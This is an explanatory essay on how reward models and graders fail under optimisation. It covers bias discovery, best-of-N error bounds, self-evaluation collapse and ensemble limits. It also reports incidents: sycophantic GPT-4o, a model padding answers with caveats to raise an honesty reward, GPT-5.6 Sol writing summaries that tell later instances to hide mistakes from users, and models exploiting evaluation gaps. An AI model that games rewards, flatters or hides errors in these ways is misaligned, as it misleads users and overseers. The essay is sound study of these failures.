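*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model, the explainer, for part of the search. The explainer is given two answers to the same prompt, is told which one the reward model scored higher, and proposes features that might explain the difference. Another model then tests each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The explainer is trained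 on the results to prefer proposals that passed both tests.

For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's proposed explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. The explanations that failed do little harm, because they can be identified from the reward model's scores without human labels.

The scores can't show which of the surviving features are biases. One reward model favoured features such as answering directly, setting out a procedure in steps and building rapport with the user. A language model, GPT-5.5, combined and filtered the candidates, keeping those that seemed unrelated to real quality. From 50 pairs of answers, this produced six suspected biases, including padding, polished language and restating the user's details. The explainer's training data included collections of known reward-model exploits, so the search wasn't wholly open-ended.

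The researchers then inserted these features into answers that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. Its score on a benchmark of such exploits rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on having found the biases. On a separate test of general judging ability, the score fell from 63.5 to 62.2.

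One of the six suspected biases is a preference for answers that give a numerical range or a level of confidence. In the paper's example, the rewritten answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, a figure that nothing in the prompt supports. Rewarding this is a mistake, though it would be reasonable to reward a figure supported by the forecaster's past results. The reward model's scores could rise by the same amount in both cases, and GPT-5.5 might also misjudge the difference if it has the same bias toward precise-sounding claims.

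## What happens when a model is trained against a grader

Most of the tests in the previous section used fixed sets of answers, but in training the answers change in response to the scores. An answer that the grader overrates is more likely to be selected in best-of-N sampling and to shape the next version of the model, so an error that is rare in a test set can become common in the model's answers.

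### Why the top-scoring answer is usually overrated

Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal quality, and a grader adds a random error to each score, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors roughly cancel over the 100 answers, but the top score is about 2.5 points too high, because the top-scoring answer is the one with the largest error. If true quality also varies, with the same variance as the errors, the top-scoring answer is on average 1.8 points better than a typical answer and overrated by another 1.8, so selecting it improves quality by only half as much as its score would indicate.

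Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this overstatement. Let v be the variance of the grader's errors, and assume that large errors are no more common than a bell curve with that variance allows. If the errors average zero, the expected overstatement of the best-scoring of K answers is at most

√(2v ln K).

The winner's error can't exceed the largest of the K errors. For any positive number λ, e^(λ × largest error) is one of the K terms e^(λ × error), so it can't exceed their sum. By assumption, each term averages at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

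average largest error ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals the bound. The table applies the bound to one grader with v = 1 and to the average of five such graders, whose error variance is 0.68 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6 and 0.20 if they are independent:

| Number of answers | One grader | Five graders, correlation 0.6 | Five independent graders |
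|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Raising the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 increases the bound by only 41%. Afrin and Shihab also show that, on average, the winner is worse than the best available answer by at most twice the bound. When they chose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem, averaging five judges instead of using one cut the overstatement by 0.107. It also raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, but that gain was barely distinguishable from zero.

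### How quality can rise and then fall

The bound doesn't apply if the grader's errors on a few answers are far larger than a bell curve would predict. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the grader overrates so much that the answer is always selected. A set of 10 answers includes one with the trick about 1% of the time, a set of 100 about 10% of the time, and a set of 1,000 about 63% of the time. As the number of candidates grows, selection shifts from mostly picking better answers to mostly picking answers with the trick.

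Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this rise and fall in 2023 and called it overoptimisation. In their simulations, one reward model stood in for true quality, and they optimised against other reward models trained to imitate it. The first model's score rose and then fell, while the imitators' scores kept rising.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) have since found the same pattern using real answer keys. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, they tested three reward models on school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose and then fell with all three as the number of candidates grew. With the reward model they studied most closely, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

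In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty limits how much the model can exploit the grader, but it doesn't correct the grader's errors, and it also holds back real improvements.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics without showing it any correct answers. The model generated six solutions to each problem. The same model, with its current parameters, then read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Training reinforced the solutions whose reward was above the average for the six solutions to that problem.

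Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of a second set of runs that used the real answers. So a model can improve a great deal by training on its own judgement, at least where checking a solution is easier than writing one. In these runs, it made little difference whether the evaluator changed along with the model or stayed a frozen copy of the original.

When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past this point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and detached from the problem, with the final answer repeated many times or described as "the only logical conclusion". The evaluator output "Yes" for these solutions even though they were wrong.

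The reward formula suggests one reason. When the model is 90% accurate, all six solutions to a problem are correct at least 53% of the time. That figure is 0.9⁶, and uneven difficulty raises it. Within those groups, any difference in reward must come from something other than whether the final answer is right, and training still reinforces whatever earned the higher reward. As the model gets more problems right, persuasive wording therefore accounts for more of what training rewards.

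Using a panel of graders didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy again fell late in training, when the model had found wording that most of the panel endorsed.

Showing the evaluator a few correct answers helped much more. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few were enough. A solution that gets a 0.99 probability of "Yes" earns −0.01, but one that gets 0.001 because it contradicts the known answer earns −6.9. These results come from one small model and one kind of problem, where the answer is a single number that the evaluator can easily compare with the known one.

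### Whether the scores mark the turning point

In these runs, the reward rose before, during and after the fall in accuracy, so an engineer who saw only the reward would have had no sign of the fall. Rentschler and Roberts found it by checking solutions against the answer key. The panel's smoother curve would, if anything, have looked more reassuring.

Graders not used in training can give an earlier warning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had several reward models rank the same answers at intervals during reinforcement learning. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weak. This suggests that the answers had moved away from the kind the graders could judge reliably. But agreement also falls while answers are still improving, so the fall doesn't show when they start to get worse.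 If the model exploits a flaw that all the graders share, agreement may not fall at all.

Counting features of the text is another check that needs no labels. In the self-evaluation runs, a sudden rise in repeated answers would have been easy to notice, but someone would still have had to read the solutions to know the rise was a bad sign. The most direct check is a small set of questions with known answers, kept out of training. With 100 questions, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would be about two standard errors.

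### Which reward models differ enough to help

Eisenstein and colleagues also investigated what makes the members of an ensemble err differently. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, using different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per task and size.

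The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they differed much more when used to select answers. Two reward models from different original training runs picked different answers as the best of the same 16 more than half the time. Reward models that shared an original training run tended to overrate each other's picks, so they were poor checks on each other.

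In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model or an ensemble of them picked the best of N summaries, and a larger reward model was used to compare that pick with an ordinary summary. The pick won 85.3% of the time for the average single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in their later training, and 90% for an ensemble whose members differed from the start of training. Lowering the score when members disagreed generally worked no better than averaging their scores.

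Training from scratch with different seeds still left errors that every member shared. After reinforcement learning against the most diverse ensembles, the researchers identified five:

- About half of the answers to requests for help were lists.
- Summaries became twice as long.
- These summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter.
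- Those shorter summaries also left out numbers.

The lists are the most surprising of these, because someone inspecting the labels would not have predicted them. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people preferred them about as often as they rejected them. The researchers suggest that training pushed the model toward kinds of answers on which all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. For the longer summaries, the labels did contain a slight preference for length, which training amplified.

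The choice of evaluator also affected the results. One evaluator, the larger reward model, had been trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. When the researchers instead used a prompted language model that hadn't been trained on those comparisons, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse. An engineer who used only the larger reward model would have overestimated how well the ensembles worked.

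These reward models were small and are now old, but the panel Rentschler and Roberts used in 2026 had models from four developers and still favored the same empty phrases. Combining models with different training histories evidently reduces their shared error but doesn't eliminate it, as the variance formulas for panels suggest.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If a grader is least reliable on unusual answers, one remedy is to mark those answers down. Yu and colleagues do this with a second, smaller network, the predictor. They train it on ordinary answers from the model that writes the candidates, and its task is to reproduce the reward model's internal activations. It does this well for answers like those it trained on and badly for others. Its error therefore measures how unfamiliar an answer is, and the adjusted score is

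reward model's score − λ × (prediction error)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor takes no labels. The figures below show the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512. The predictor had trained only on problems like those in the first row.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
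| Harder mathematics | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline in every row but didn't quite remove it, although the paper describes accuracy on school mathematics as rising steadily with the number of candidates. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model was a poor guide there, and no engineer could have known that from its scores.

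However, a familiar answer is not necessarily correct. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. That answer also lacked the required format for the final number, which is probably why the predictor rated it as unusual. Some of the gain may therefore come from discarding badly formatted answers.

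This means the method can't catch an error in an answer that looks ordinary. If a model misreads a problem the same way in most of its attempts, answers based on that misreading look familiar, and the penalty favours them. Nor does the penalty correct a grader that overrates long answers if the model usually writes long answers. It can also reject a good solution because it is original.

Improving the predictor doesn't solve this. The versions that reproduced the activations most accurately gave slightly worse results, apparently because they also reproduced them well for unusual answers. Yu and colleagues tested only selecting answers from a fixed model. In reinforcement learning, a model could learn to write bad answers whose activations the predictor reproduces well, because the predictor is also a learned network with errors the model can exploit.

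### A reward model with visible weights

An ordinary reward model's preference for sycophancy is spread over billions of parameters. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model that represents this preference as a single number. They converted the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, a long document of principles, into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores an answer on the criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores.

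Three models each ranked sets of answers using the constitution as a guide. The team then set the initial weights by fitting them to 89 of the criteria so that the weighted sum reproduced each model's rankings. To score sycophancy, one of the criteria, the grader compared an answer with new answers to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the substance had changed.

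The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy should have had a negative weight. Its weight was negative for GPT-OSS 20B and close to zero for Qwen3 14B, but positive for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's rankings thus rewarded behaviour it had been instructed to discourage. The positive weight might partly reflect a quality that often accompanies agreement, such as warmth, if no other criterion captured it. But even then, a model trained on this reward would have had an incentive to flatter.

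Because the team could see the reward's weight on sycophancy, they could change it to penalize sycophancy. They used the new reward to choose the best answer to each request from a fixed set, then trained the models on the chosen answers. Afterward, they asked the models to rate the same text after users had said they liked it or disliked it. The difference between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, including on a type of text left out of training. Some of the difference remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave a flattering answer too low a sycophancy score.

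The researchers, not Gemma, detected the bias, because they had included sycophancy as a criterion and knew which sign its weight should have. They suggest requiring every criterion's weight to have the intended sign, which would automatically catch the same mistake for every listed criterion. Training could still push the model toward a behaviour that isn't on the list. The researchers also didn't test how well the reward holds up in reinforcement learning, where the model can search for answers that exploit the scoring.

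A limited set of criteria can also keep a bias out of a trained model without anyone detecting the bias. The team deliberately altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, but the weighted criteria hardly did. The criteria could capture that the model treated men and women differently, but not which group benefited, so they could not directly represent the preference in the labels.

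### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the failed checks in unusual detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably added to the problem, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

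Before the release, results on the standard tests of behaviour generally looked good. In a comparison with the old version, the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease.

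The testers had noticed a distortion but had not named it, so they had little to set against favourable numbers. The user comparison was also a weak check for flattery, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and preferences, the same kind of signal that had probably made the model more flattering. A more flattering model could be expected to do well on it, just as Roxanne's gauge could be expected to match her own reading of it.

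By Sunday, within two days of wider use, OpenAI's monitoring of early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Users' reactions therefore contributed to the error and helped expose it. An answer that pleases someone in the moment can look different after more conversations, or when many people compare their experiences.

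### Developers' reports from 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company trained an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that, unknown to its staff, strongly favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. The pattern also spread to other modes through later training.

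OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. Employees who tested that model noticed the goblins immediately. They are easy to spot because hardly anyone expects them in an answer about code. A slight excess of confidence or praise would be just as systematic but much harder to notice.

Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview adding many warnings and caveats during training because they raised its score under a reward for honesty. The company went back to a version saved three days earlier and changed the training environment. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had the opposite fault and penalised hedging, so a developer can't assume that the error always goes in the same direction.

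In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month to review them, and found some kind of problem in more than 10%. Human reviewers provide an outside check, but they make mistakes. In this case, they had dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms when the problems were real.

A more serious case took longer to find. During long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries so a later instance of the model could continue the work, and some included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, OpenAI believes that misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training. On 9 July, 40 days after that training run ended, a monitoring system detected the behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries.

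Incidents like these show that a faulty reward can get past the checks of well-resourced developers. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because developers reconstruct those afterwards and often change several things at once. They also can't show how common such faults are, since a distortion shared by users, testers and monitoring systems would produce no incident to report. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* quotes OpenAI's caution that its cases are individual and don't measure frequency.

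The company Gray Swan tested how often finished models exploit gaps in an evaluation instead of doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rates over 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model with a low rate rarely exploited the gaps in those scenarios, but the graders used to train it may still have had errors, since a model can learn to flatter from a biased reward without ever looking for a loophole.
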